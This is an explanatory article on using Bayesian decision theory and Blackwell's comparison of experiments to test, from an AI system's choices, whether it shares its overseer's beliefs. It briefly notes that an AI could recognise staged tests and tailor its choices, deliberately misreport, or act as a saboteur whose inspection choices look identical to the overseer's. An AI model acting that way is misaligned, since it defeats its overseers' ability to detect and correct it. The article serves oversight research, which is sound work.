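# Testing from its choices whether an AI system shares its overseer's beliefs

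## What does it mean for an AI system to share its overseer's beliefs?

Decision theory explains an agent's choice by how probable the agent thinks each possible state of the world is and how good or bad it thinks each outcome would be. An AI system that decides on someone's behalf may want something that person does not want, or it may want the same things but have different beliefs about the facts. Either difference will sometimes lead it to act as the person would not have, and the action alone rarely shows which difference was the cause.

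The *overseer* is the person or body whose beliefs and aims serve as the standard for the AI system. An overseer can look for differences from this standard by watching which tests the system chooses to run before acting, what it would give up to see the results, and what it does after seeing them. Economists have long inferred people's beliefs and aims from their choices, and researchers now try this with large language models.

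### The release decision

Take an overseer and an AI system that face the same question, whether to release a piece of software that may have a serious fault. The world could be in one of two *states*: the software is safe, or it is faulty. There are two actions, release and hold. A *utility* is a number for how good an action is in a given state, by the agent's own lights. The overseer's utilities are these:

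| | Software is safe | Software is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, calls this package of states, actions and utilities a *decision problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such utilities are unique only once someone has fixed a zero point and a unit. An AI system with the numbers +10, −80 and 0 would therefore have the same utility as the overseer for every purpose that matters here, because a faulty release would still lose eight times what a safe one gains.

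The overseer does not know which state is actual. Their *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any test result, is 0.2 for faulty and 0.8 for safe. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying the action's utility in each state by that state's probability and adding the results. Releasing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8 and holding has 0, so without further evidence the overseer holds. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected utility of releasing is (1 − p) − 8p = 1 − 9p, which is above zero only when p is below one-ninth (about 0.11).

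### One update, and what it is worth

In decision theory, an *experiment* is any source of evidence that can be described by the probability of each result in each state. (Many call it a Blackwell experiment, after the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out when one experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision maker.) For example, suppose the overseer can first run an automated test suite that safe software passes 90 per cent of the time and faulty software passes 30 per cent of the time.

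Out of 1,000 pieces of software like this one, the overseer expects 800 to be safe, of which 720 pass, and 200 to be faulty, of which 60 pass. That makes 780 passes, 60 of them from faulty software. After a pass, then, the probability of a fault should be 60/780, about 0.077. Of the 220 that fail, 140 are faulty, so after a failure it should be 140/220, about 0.636. These are the overseer's *posteriors*, the probabilities they hold after seeing the result, and the rule behind the arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

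P(faulty | pass) = P(pass | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(pass) = 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.78 ≈ 0.077

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of faulty to safe are 1 to 4. Faulty software is a third as likely to pass as safe software (0.3 against 0.9), so a pass has a *likelihood ratio* of one-third. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 1 to 12, which is again a probability of 1 in 13. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 7 and moves the odds to 7 to 4. Using odds separates the agent's prior from its reading of the evidence, which is expressed by the likelihood ratio.

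Averaged over the two results, weighted by their probabilities, the posterior equals the prior: 0.78 × 0.077 + 0.22 × 0.636 ≈ 0.2. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can expect a test to change its beliefs, but it cannot expect the change to go in a particular direction on average.

The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from seeing a result before acting. It equals the expected utility of the best action at each posterior, averaged over the results, minus the expected utility of the best action at the prior. A pass has probability 0.78, and after a pass the overseer releases, with an expected utility of 1 − 9/13, or about 0.31. After a failure they hold and get 0. The average is 0.24. Without the test they would hold and get 0, so the test is worth 0.24 to them, and they should run it if doing so reduces their utility by less than that.

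A perfect test would be worth 0.8. A weaker suite that faulty software passes 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to this overseer, even though its results carry evidence. A pass would lower the probability of a fault only to 0.14, still above one-ninth, so the overseer would hold whatever the result. Free evidence never has negative value, however. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximise expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his proof assumes Bayesian updating.

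### Shared priors and shared posteriors

"The system has the same beliefs as its overseer" could mean that the two started from the same prior, that they give each result the same likelihood ratio, or that they arrive at the same posterior. They can easily match in one of these ways and differ in another.

Suppose the AI system has the same prior as the overseer and agrees with them about how reliable the test suite is, but only the system has seen the software pass. The system puts the probability of a fault at 0.077 and would release the software. The overseer still puts it at 0.2 and would hold it. This disagreement is not a problem, because it would disappear if the overseer saw the result. If the overseer insisted on equal posteriors here, the system would have to ignore what it has learned.

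A capable system's beliefs will ordinarily differ from its overseer's, since people often consult such a system because it has better information. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who asks an AI for the probabilities that bear on a decision, such as whether to recommend a cardiac ablation, a procedure on the heart. Both an aligned AI, which tries to help the designer, and a misaligned one, which tries to harm them, know the true probabilities, while the designer does not. In this model, then, a difference between the AI's beliefs and the designer's is not in itself evidence of whether the AI is aligned.

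Agreement can mislead too. An AI system could have the overseer's utility but a more pessimistic prior, giving a one-third probability that the software is faulty. It could also trust the test suite more, believing that faulty software passes only 15 per cent of the time. For this system, a pass has a likelihood ratio of one-sixth, which lowers its odds of a fault from 1 to 2 to 1 to 12, exactly the odds the overseer reaches.

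| Results seen | Overseer: probability of a fault | Overseer's action | AI system: probability of a fault | AI system's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Hold | 0.33 | Hold |
| One pass | 0.077 | Release | 0.077 | Release |
| One failure | 0.64 | Hold | 0.81 | Hold |
| One failure, two passes | 0.16 | Hold | 0.106 | Release |

The last row assumes that the runs are independent given the state. Comparing the system's and the overseer's posteriors after a single pass would show perfect agreement, and comparing only their actions would show no difference after one or two runs. On the third run, their actions can differ, with the system shipping software that the overseer would have held back.

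Economists often start by assuming that people share a prior. Under this common prior assumption, or "Harsanyi doctrine", people with no information would assign the same probabilities. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* explains that any difference in their probabilities should then come from a difference in the information they have received. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* defines a belief as a prior conditioned on information, so an agent's beliefs vary only with its information.

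Whether rational agents must share a prior is disputed. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (2008) asks why economists accept that utilities differ from person to person but, in practice, do not accept the same of probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. If there is no good reason to treat them differently, an AI system could be rational and still have a different prior from its overseer's. The overseer would then have to find out what the system's prior is, because they could not count on reason alone to bring it into line with their own.

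### Reading beliefs off choices

*Revealed preference* is the inference from an agent's choices to the beliefs and utility that would explain them. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers' purchases. Each choice rules out some explanations. Suppose the AI system has the overseer's utility and interprets the test suite's results as the overseer does. If it holds when it has no evidence, its prior for a fault must be at least 1/9. If it releases after a pass, its prior can be at most 3/11, since anything higher would leave the posterior above 1/9. Together, these choices put the prior between 0.11 and 0.27. This range depends heavily on the assumption about utility, because a system with a prior of 0.05 that assigned a faulty release a utility of −30 would have made the same two choices.

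In principle the method can go much further. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of options satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, along with a utility that is unique up to its scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a coin. Suppose someone must choose between a prize if the coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If they pick heads, they presumably think heads is more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to them either way. Savage's result requires a very large set of options, including many that nobody could carry out.

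Real tests can record only finitely many choices. For that setting, Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends "if and only if" results, which show that the choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some prior and some utility would explain them. A system that passes is coherent, but Andrews stresses that the prior and utility behind its choices could still be terrible, so an overseer still has to compare the system's beliefs with their own. There is also some doubt about what the "agent" is when the system is a language model. Andrews suggests fixing a role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. Within a role, he would count it as a failure if rewording a problem led to inconsistent choices.

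Some would say that even a complete record of choices could only show that a system acts *as if* it had certain beliefs. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) distinguishes two views of what beliefs and preferences are. Behaviourists hold that they are only a way of redescribing behaviour, while mentalists hold that they are real but not directly observable, like electrons. The paper defends mentalism. An overseer can use the tests without choosing between these views, as long as they read "the system's prior is 0.2" as a claim about what would explain its choices.

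### Why not simply ask?

It would be easier to ask the system how probable it thinks a fault is, and an answer of "0.2" is more precise than a range from 0.11 to 0.27. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) notes the same advantage in the related problem of telling an AI agent what a person wants: a statement can in principle be as exact as one likes, while a limited number of choices typically cannot determine a preference exactly. Yet in its experiment, an AI agent given a person's 13 past choices did better overall than one given the person's own written instructions, seemingly because people are not very good at putting their preferences into words.

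Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the probability a language model states may be unconnected to any decision it makes, and that fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour) could teach it to state distorted probabilities. This worry has some basis, since in medical diagnosis tasks the models' decisions carried information that their stated probabilities left out. Experimenters can pay people to report their beliefs accurately, but giving a model a similar incentive requires assuming that one knows what it values, which is part of what the overseer is trying to find out.

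Choices at least bear directly on what the overseer cares about, which is whether the software is released. But they can also be deceptive. Yamin and colleagues, who compare reports with decisions, say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting. A system that recognised that a release decision was staged could presumably also tailor its choices to its observers.

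To infer an AI system's prior from its choices, the overseer must assume that the system updates by Bayes' rule, so that its posterior after each result follows from its prior and its reading of the evidence. The overseer must also assume that the system's preferences are stable, so that it acts on the same utility in the test as when the release is real.

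## Which choices between experiments can tell two agents apart?

Assume for now that the AI system updates by Bayes' rule and has stable preferences. The overseer offers it a choice between two inspections of the software. The system picks one, sees the result and decides whether to release the software, and the overseer compares its pick with the one they would have made. For some pairs of inspections, this comparison cannot reveal any difference between the system and the overseer, because one inspection is at least as good as the other for every Bayesian, whatever their prior and utility. A theorem by David Blackwell identifies exactly these pairs.

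### Adding noise to an inspection

Inspection A reads "clear" for 90 per cent of safe software and 27 per cent of faulty software, and "warning" for the rest. Suppose a technician passes on the reading but, at random, reports the opposite one time in ten. The technician then reports "clear" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for safe software and 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.316 for faulty software.

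The technician's noisy copy is a *garbling* of A: an experiment that someone could produce by taking A's result and randomising it without knowing the state. Formally, an experiment Q is a garbling of an experiment P if there is a table of probabilities K such that

Q(y | s) = Σₓ P(x | s) × K(x, y) for every state s and every result y.

Here K(x, y) is the probability of reporting y when the original result was x, and it must be the same in every state. For the noisy copy, K is 0.9 for passing a reading on and 0.1 for swapping it. Throwing information away also counts as garbling, such as running a test twice and forgetting the second result (Liang 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*).

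The *Blackwell order* places one experiment above another if the second is a garbling of the first. A is therefore above its noisy copy. Experiments in which each result has the same probability in every state are at the bottom, because anyone can imitate them by ignoring what they have observed and drawing a result at random with those probabilities.

### Why no Bayesian prefers the noisy copy

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is worth at least as much as another to every Bayesian, in every decision problem, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved the "if" half for any number of states but the "only if" half just for two, and did not know whether it held for more. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the general result for experiments with finitely many outcomes,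 and gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many.

The "if" half holds because an overseer with A can imitate the noisy copy. Suppose they would release the software after a clear reading from the copy. If they have A instead, they can roll the technician's die themselves, releasing after nine in ten of A's clear readings and one in ten of its warnings. They then release safe software with probability 0.82 and faulty software with probability 0.316, exactly as with the copy, so their expected utility is the same. But they can do better by ignoring the die and releasing after all of A's clear readings and none of its warnings. Releasing after the other tenth of the clear readings adds 0.029 to their expected utility, and no longer releasing after a tenth of the warnings adds 0.109. A is then worth 0.288 to them, against 0.150 for the copy.

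The imitation works in each state separately, so it works whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the states and however it values the outcomes. Any plan that uses the noisy copy has an equally good counterpart that uses A, so the best plan using A is at least as good as the best plan using the noisy copy.

### What a ranked pair can test

So two Bayesians cannot have opposite preferences between A and its noisy copy. If an AI system would give something up to have the copy instead of A, it is not acting as a Bayesian who cares only about the release decision. That makes ranked pairs a good check to run before inferring anything about the system's priors from its other choices.

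The check is easy to get wrong because Blackwell's theorem allows ties. Take an AI system with the overseer's utility but a prior of 0.5. A clear reading from A lowers its probability of a fault only to 0.23, well above the one-ninth at which release becomes worthwhile, so it would hold whatever the reading. Neither A nor the noisy copy has any value to this system, so it could pick the copy without making a mistake. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) makes the same point about tests on a finite set of choices. If choosing an experiment shows only that the agent likes it at least as much as the alternative, an agent that is indifferent between all experiments would fit any record of choices. The paper therefore treats each choice as a strict preference.

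An overseer can get closer to a strict preference by attaching a small reward to A, such as a lower inspection fee. A Bayesian who values the reward will take A, even if it has no use for the reading. A system that gives up the reward to get the noisy copy has failed, perhaps because it makes an updating error that breaks Blackwell's theorem, or because it prefers less clear evidence.

A system that chooses the copy over A has also failed whatever it believes about A's reliability. Even if it thinks faulty software gets past A half the time, randomly swapping A's readings still produces a garbling of A, so the copy remains the worse choice given the system's own beliefs. This doesn't hold for comparisons between unrelated inspections, which an agent may rank differently simply because it disagrees about how reliable they are.

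All this holds only if the noisy copy is made from A's reading. Liang points out that a garbling relation between two experiments does not determine how their results are correlated. Suppose the overseer has a separate inspection with the same probabilities as the noisy copy, 0.82 and 0.316, but with errors independent of A's. It still ranks below A for someone who can have only one of them. But for the AI system with a prior of 0.5, a clear reading from both would lower the probability of a fault to about 0.104, just under one-ninth, so it would release. Either inspection alone is worth nothing to this system, but the two together are worth about 0.028. It is therefore sensible for the system to ask for the second inspection after seeing A, but not to pay for a noisy copy of a reading it already has.

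Ranked pairs can still reveal one difference between Bayesians, which is how much each would pay for the more informative experiment. The overseer would pay up to 0.138 to have A rather than its noisy copy, and the AI system would pay nothing. Detecting this difference requires prices, or some other way to tell a strict preference from a tie, because a record of which inspection each of them picked would not show it.

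### A pair that the order does not rank

Inspection B reads "clear" for only 20 per cent of safe software, but never for faulty software. The overseer would release the software after a clear reading and hold it otherwise, so B is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to them. For the AI system, with a prior of 0.5, B is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

| Value of information | Overseer (prior 0.2) | AI system (prior 0.5) |
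|---|---|---|
| Inspection A | 0.288 | 0 |
| Noisy copy of A | 0.150 | 0 |
| Inspection B | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The overseer picks A and the AI system picks B. Both are Bayesians with the same utility function and the same view of how the inspections work, so their different choices must come from different priors.

This reversal could not happen if either inspection were a garbling of the other. Someone imitating B from A's readings could never clear faulty software, because B never does. Faulty software can produce either of A's readings, so they could never report "clear" at all, whereas B sometimes clears safe software. Someone imitating A from B's readings would have to turn 27 per cent of B's warnings into clears, because A clears 27 per cent of faulty software and B always gives it a warning. That would clear 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 of safe software. Even if they also kept every clear reading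 from B, they would clear only 0.416 of safe software, compared with A's 0.9.

Blackwell's 1951 paper has a quicker test for experiments with two states and two results. Each experiment's two results turn a prior of 0.5 into two posteriors, which are the ends of an interval. One experiment ranks above another exactly when its interval contains the other's.

| Inspection | Posterior for a fault after "clear" | Posterior for a fault after "warning" |
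|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Noisy copy of A | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| B | 0 | 0.56 |

The copy's interval lies inside A's. A's and B's intervals overlap, but neither contains the other. The prior of 0.5 is only a convention. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that the ranking is the same under any prior that gives every state some probability.

The pair also shows why the "only if" half of the theorem is true. Any plan for using an inspection can be described by two numbers, the chance of releasing safe software and the chance of releasing faulty software. With A, releasing on "clear" gives 0.9 and 0.27. Plotted as points, all the plans available with A, including random mixtures, form a four-sided region. Every plan in it releases faulty software at least 0.3 times as often as safe software. Releasing on B's "clear" gives 0.2 and 0, which is outside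 the region. Because the region is convex, a straight line separates that point from the region, and the slope of the line is a rate of exchange between releasing safe software and releasing faulty software. An agent whose prior and utility imply that rate does better with B. The AI system is one such agent, because with its prior of 0.5 it gains from a plan only if the plan releases safe software more than eight times as often as faulty software.

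The general proof uses the same kind of argument in more dimensions. With two states, though, overseers need only consider release decisions. QuantEcon explains that experiments can be compared using only payoffs that are zero up to some probability and then rise in a straight line, which is the shape of the choice between holding and releasing. So if two inspections are unranked, each is the better choice for some loss from a faulty release.

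Rankings become rarer as the number of states grows. In Blackwell's example, an experiment has two results, and the first has probabilities 0, ½ and 1 in three states. It ranks above another two-result experiment only if the other's middle probability is exactly the average of its outer two, so even a tiny change to the numbers can destroy the ranking. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a test for cases where the better experiment has as many results as there are states. Suppose the software could be safe, slightly faulty or seriously faulty. Each result then has two likelihood ratios, one for each kind of fault against "safe", which are the coordinates of a point on a graph. If the first experiment's three points form a triangle, a second experiment is a garbling of the first exactly when all its points fall inside the triangle or on its edge.

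If the system may run an inspection several times, the overseer has to compare whole batches. Blackwell showed that a ranked pair stays ranked when both inspections are repeated equally often, but some unranked pairs become ranked. A and B stay unranked because one clear reading from B proves that the software is safe, which no number of clear readings from A can do, while B's warnings are always weaker evidence of a fault than the same number of warnings from A. For three or more states, there is no simple general rule. Liu found a pair that meets every condition in one proposed test but stays unranked however often both inspections are repeated.

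### Designing a separating pair

The overseer and the AI system can disagree about an unranked pair, but they don't always. The noisy copy of A and inspection B are also unranked, and both agents prefer B. Knowing what makes an inspection valuable to each agent helps to find a pair on which they will choose differently.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value exactly when some result would make an action that was optimal at the prior no longer optimal. In the release decision, that result must be strong enough to move the agent from holding to releasing, or from releasing to holding. How strong depends on the prior. The overseer and the AI system both release only when the odds of a fault are below 1 to 8. The overseer starts at 1 to 4, so they need a result with a likelihood ratio below 1/2 to switch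 to releasing. The AI system starts at 1 to 1, so it needs one below 1/8. This threshold is the agent's *switching ratio*.

A's clear reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lies between the two switching ratios, so it makes the overseer switch but not the AI system. B's clear reading has a likelihood ratio of zero and makes both switch. Weber (2009) also describes two-result experiments by their likelihood ratios in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, since an agent needs only the ratio for the result it has seen to update on that result.

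For an agent that would otherwise hold, an inspection with one persuasive result is worth

(1 − p) × c × (1 − r/t),

where p is the agent's prior for a fault, c is the chance of the persuasive result if the software is safe, r is that result's likelihood ratio and t is the agent's switching ratio. For the overseer and inspection A this gives 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3/0.5) = 0.288, as before. If r is at or above t, the result does not persuade the agent and the inspection is worth nothing.

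The overseer first chooses an inspection whose clear reading falls between the two switching ratios, so that it is useful only to the overseer. They then choose a second, B, whose clear reading falls below both ratios but which clears software so rarely that they still prefer the first. If B cleared more than 36 per cent of safe software, the overseer would prefer it too, and the two agents would no longer disagree. If the rate were very close to 36 per cent, the overseer would be almost indifferent, and a small error in their estimate of either inspection could reverse their choice. If it were very close to zero, the AI system would be almost indifferent. A rate of about 22 per cent gives each agent a margin of about 0.11, so B's 20 per cent is close to the best available.

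An overseer may worry more about a system that is too confident in the software. Suppose the AI system's prior for a fault is 0.05. It would release the software without an inspection, and only a warning with a likelihood ratio above 2.375 would stop it. A choice between A and B does not expose this system, because it and the overseer both prefer A. A better pair is B and a new inspection, C, which clears all safe software and 60 per cent of faulty software. The overseer would hold even after a clear reading from C, so C is worth nothing to them and they pick B. The AI system would release even after a warning from B, which has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so B is worth nothing to it. It picks C, which would stop it from releasing 40 per cent of faulty software, a benefit worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 8 = 0.16. The weaker reading of each inspection, C's "clear" at 0.6 and B's "warning" at 1.25,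 falls between the switching ratios of 0.5 and 2.375, where the overseer holds and the system releases.

The overseer has to guess at a difference before designing a pair to detect it, and a pair designed for one difference can miss others. Starting with inspections whose results fall close to the overseer's switching ratio helps, because a modest difference in prior can then decide whether a result matters. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) shows how large the effect can be. Two people win 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true. They begin with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first state, and both see a weak clue in its favour. The first person is then fairly sure and would pay only about 0.02 for a further clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. The second still thinks the other state is more likely, but less firmly, and would pay about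 0.19.

Differences in utility also change the switching ratio. An AI system that shared the overseer's prior of 0.2 but gave a faulty release a utility of −32 would have a switching ratio of 1/8, the same as the system with a prior of 0.5. It would value A at 0 and B at 0.16, so it too would pick B. The overseer can therefore infer from the reversal that the system needs stronger evidence than they do before it will release, but not whether its prior or its utility is the reason.

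## Can a ranking of experiments reveal the agent's prior?

The AI system with a prior of 0.5 and the one that would lose 32 from a faulty release both pick inspection B, and no further comparison would tell them apart. The overseer could not work out a system's prior even from its complete ranking of every possible experiment, because any prior that gives each state a nonzero probability fits the ranking when paired with a suitable utility. The overseer can still learn from the ranking how strong the evidence must be before the system changes its decision.

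### Finding where the decision changes

Whitmeyer considers an observer who knows that an agent is Bayesian and knows the possible states, but does not know the agent's utility. At first, Whitmeyer also assumes that the observer knows the agent's prior. The observer has a finite list of comparisons between experiments, each a strict preference or a tie, and wants to recover as much of the decision problem as possible.

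His method relies on the *value function*, V, which gives the expected utility of the best action at each belief. If p is the probability of a fault, the overseer's value function is

V(p) = max(0, 1 − 9p).

It falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1/9, where the overseer switches from releasing to holding, and stays at zero for larger p. A value function is always the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, so it is convex, which means it can bend upwards but never downwards.

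The value of an experiment is the average of V over the posteriors minus V at the prior. On a straight stretch of V, the average of V at two points equals V at their average, so an experiment whose posteriors all lie on one straight stretch has zero value. The observer can therefore look for the bends in V by checking which experiments have positive value to the agent.

Three comparisons are enough to find the only bend in the overseer's V. The first is between no inspection and a fault finder that catches half of all faults and never flags safe software. If the fault finder flags something, the overseer's probability of a fault rises to 1. If it flags nothing, the probability drops from 0.2 to 1/9, where releasing is no better than holding. The overseer is therefore indifferent between the two options. This indifference shows that V is straight from 1/9 to 1, because a bend between those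 points would give the fault finder some value.

Another inspection certifies half of all safe software, catches three-quarters of all faults and otherwise reports "no finding", which again puts the probability of a fault at 1/9. The overseer would be just as happy with a version that combined "certified" and "no finding" into a single result, because they are willing to release after either. So V is also straight from 0 to 1/9. But the overseer strictly prefers a fault finder that also certifies half of all safe software to the plain one, so V must bend somewhere, and the only place left is 1/9.

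Whitmeyer proves that a finite list like this exists for every decision problem with finitely many states and useful actions. With more than two states, the stretches become flat-sided regions of belief, one for each action. Whitmeyer uses a tie to show that V is flat over each region and a strict preference to show that it bends between each pair of neighbouring regions.

The result is weaker in practice than it may sound, because the observer must already know that the bend is at 1/9 to write down the right list. An overseer who doesn't know where an AI system's bend is would have to search for it. Suppose the system has a prior of 0.2 and places no value on a fault finder that catches 40 per cent of faults, but some value on one that catches 60 per cent. Its bend then lies between 0.091 and 0.130. Each further comparison can halve that range, but no finite number of strict preferences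 will narrow it to a point.

### A saboteur with the same ranking

The observer learns the regions only "up to relabeling", as Whitmeyer puts it, meaning that they know where the agent switches from one action to another but not which action is which. This matters a great deal to an overseer, because a saboteur can value an inspection exactly as the overseer does. For example, a saboteur might have a prior of 0.2 and the overseer's utilities with the signs reversed, so that releasing faulty software gives it +8 and releasing safe software gives it −1. Without an inspection, it would release the software, with an expected utility of 0.8. With inspection A, it would release only after a warning, with an expected utility of 1.088. A is therefore worth 0.288 to the saboteur, the same as it is worth to the overseer.

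The saboteur and the overseer also place the same value on every other experiment, because the saboteur's value function is the overseer's plus the straight line 9p − 1, and adding a straight line never changes what information is worth. Both agents want to know whether the software is faulty, but for opposite reasons. The overseer would catch the saboteur by watching what it did after a single warning from A, but not by watching which inspections it chose.

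An AI system's choices also don't reveal a loss that is the same for every action. Suppose the system loses 5 whenever the software is faulty, whatever it does, on top of the usual payoffs. Its expected extra loss is a straight-line function of its belief that the software is faulty, and is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the system's ranking of experiments or its release decisions. The system's choices also don't reveal actions that aren't the best choice at any belief, or duplicates of other actions.

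On the other hand, the overseer may discover an option they did not know the system had. An agent with a prior of 0.2 and only the overseer's two actions gains nothing from a fault finder that catches 30 per cent of faults. If the system values one, its value function must have a bend where the overseer did not expect one, perhaps because the system is considering a third action.

### How much do the regions leave open?

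Whitmeyer remarks that, apart from an added straight line, the regions determine the value function "up to one degree of freedom". This does not always hold, as a problem with two states and three regions shows. Suppose the overseer could also release the software to a small pilot group, which is worth +0.4 if the software is safe and −0.8 if it is faulty. They would then release it fully below a fault probability of 1/13, run the pilot between 1/13 and 1/3, and hold above 1/3. At their prior of 0.2, they would run the pilot.

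An AI system with the same prior values the pilot and holding exactly as the overseer does, but gives a full release +0.7 if the software is safe and −4.4 if it is faulty. Its cut-offs are also 1/13 and 1/3, so it would take the same action as the overseer after any result. But its value function bends only half as sharply at 1/13, and it ranks some experiments differently:

| | Overseer | AI system |
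|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a quarter of safe software | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Fault finder that catches half of all faults | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The overseer would choose the certificate, because they gain more from full release, and the AI system would choose the fault finder. In an example from De Lara and Gossner with cut-offs at 1/3 and 4/5, the slope of the value function likewise changes by 3 at one and by 2.5 at the other, and neither number can be calculated from the cut-offs.

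So with two states and three regions, two numbers remain free, one for the sharpness of each bend. Whitmeyer's remark is right when there are only two regions. It can also be right with more states, because the bends along the borders of three regions have to balance where the regions meet at a point.

Further comparisons can recover the relative sharpness of the bends. The overseer is indifferent between the fault finder and a certificate for one-sixth of safe software, while the AI system is indifferent when the certificate is for one-third. The only thing no ranking can determine is the overall scale, because doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences. Whitmeyer's proof of the indeterminacy relies only on the scale being undetermined, so his formal results still hold. The example also shows that the system's choice between experiments can reveal a difference that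 its actions would not, whatever evidence it received.

To fix the scale, Whitmeyer adds *utility differences*, which specify how much more utility the agent gets from one experiment than from another. If the observer knows the agent's prior, the ranking and finitely many utility differences determine the agent's utility up to an amount that does not depend on its action. But an overseer cannot observe a utility difference directly. They could see that a system would pay a fee of 10 for A, but would still have to know how much utility the system loses by paying it.

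If the overseer does have a common unit, they can also learn something from a system that values information more than they do. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, proves that one agent values every experiment at least as much as another does, at every prior the two might share, exactly when the first in effect faces the second's decision plus a separate one. In his example, a diner choosing a starter and a dessert at an unknown restaurant has more use for information than one choosing only a starter. An AI system that would give up more than the overseer for every inspection may therefore be using the results for something besides the release. It may also just care more about the release, since doubling the overseer's utilities is equivalent to facing the same decision twice.

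### Which rankings could a Bayesian have?

So far we have assumed that the agent is Bayesian. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, ask how an outside observer could check this. Their observer sees how much utility an agent gets from each experiment, but not its prior or its actions. They prove that these utilities could come from a Bayesian agent with some decision problem if and only if they meet two conditions. First, the value of an experiment must be a sum over its results, where each result contributes its probability multiplied by a number that depends only on the posterior. Second, merging several results into one must never make an experiment more valuable.

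The sum has two consequences that an overseer could look for. Merging two results that lead to the same posterior should not reduce a report's value to the agent, so a system should not value a report more for dividing "clear" into "clear, on an odd-numbered day" and "clear, on an even-numbered day". The value lost by merging some results should also not depend on how the inspection reports the others. If a report has two grades of pass and two grades of warning, merging the warnings should reduce its value to the agent by the same amount whether or not the report also merges the passes.

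The published version, Azrieli and Lehrer (2008), also characterises the rankings that a decision problem can produce. One requirement, which follows directly from the sum, is that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third inspection to a coin toss between B and that third inspection. A system that judged inspections only by their worst possible result would fail this requirement, because it would be indifferent between the two coin tosses if the third inspection could produce a result worse than any of A's or B's.

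An agent can pass these checks without caring about the release. Azrieli and Lehrer discuss entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all states are equally likely. A purely curious system that ranked inspections by how much they reduced entropy on average would meet both conditions. Its ranking would match that of a Bayesian with infinitely many actions, but it could not match that of an agent with finitely many, because such an agent's value function consists of straight pieces, as Azrieli and Lehrer show, and entropy curves everywhere. The curious system would place some value on every informative inspection, including fault finders too weak to change the overseer's decision.

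A complete ranking determines the whole value function apart from its scale and an added straight line. If the agent has finitely many useful actions, a well-chosen finite list of ties and preferences can do the same. The complete ranking works without anyone knowing in advance where the value function bends or how many times. With infinitely many actions, the value function may curve, and a finite list can then only approximate it.

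But neither kind of ranking reveals anything about the agent's prior. Azrieli and Lehrer point out that their conditions do not involve the prior, so values that fit one prior that gives every state positive probability also fit every other such prior.

### The prior and the utility enter only as a product

The reason is visible in the formula for what an experiment is worth. With experiment P, an agent with prior μ and utility u expects to get

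W(P) = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ μ(s) × P(x | s) × u(a, s).

For each result x, the agent picks the action a that gives the highest sum over the states s, and W is the total of these highest sums. No posterior appears in the formula because the probability of x cancels out. Bayes' rule divides μ(s) × P(x | s) by that probability, and averaging over the results multiplies by it.

The prior and the utility appear in the formula only as the product μ(s) × u(a, s). Two agents with the same products therefore agree on the value of every experiment and on which action to choose after each result. If one agent's products are a fixed positive multiple of the other's, their values differ by that factor, but their rankings and actions are the same.

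Compare the overseer with an AI system that has a prior of 0.5, gets +1 from a safe release and loses only 2 from a faulty one:

| | Overseer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for safe × utility of release | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Prior for faulty × utility of release | 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 |
| Value of inspection A | 0.288 | 0.18 |
| Value of inspection B | 0.16 | 0.10 |

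Every number on the right is 0.625 times the one on the left, as it would be for any other experiment. The AI system puts the odds of a fault four times as high as the overseer does, but a faulty release is only a quarter as bad for it, so the two differences cancel. Both agents hold when they have no evidence, release after a result with a likelihood ratio below one-half, and hold after one with a ratio above it. After a clear reading from A, both release, although the overseer puts the probability of a fault at 0.07 and the AI system at 0.23.

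This AI system is one of infinitely many that would behave like the overseer. A system that is almost certain the software is safe (a prior of 0.05) would do so if it assigned a loss of 38 to a faulty release, and so would a system that is almost certain the software is faulty (a prior of 0.9) if it assigned a loss of about 0.22. A system that released everything and never wanted an inspection might think that faults were impossible, or it might not care about them.

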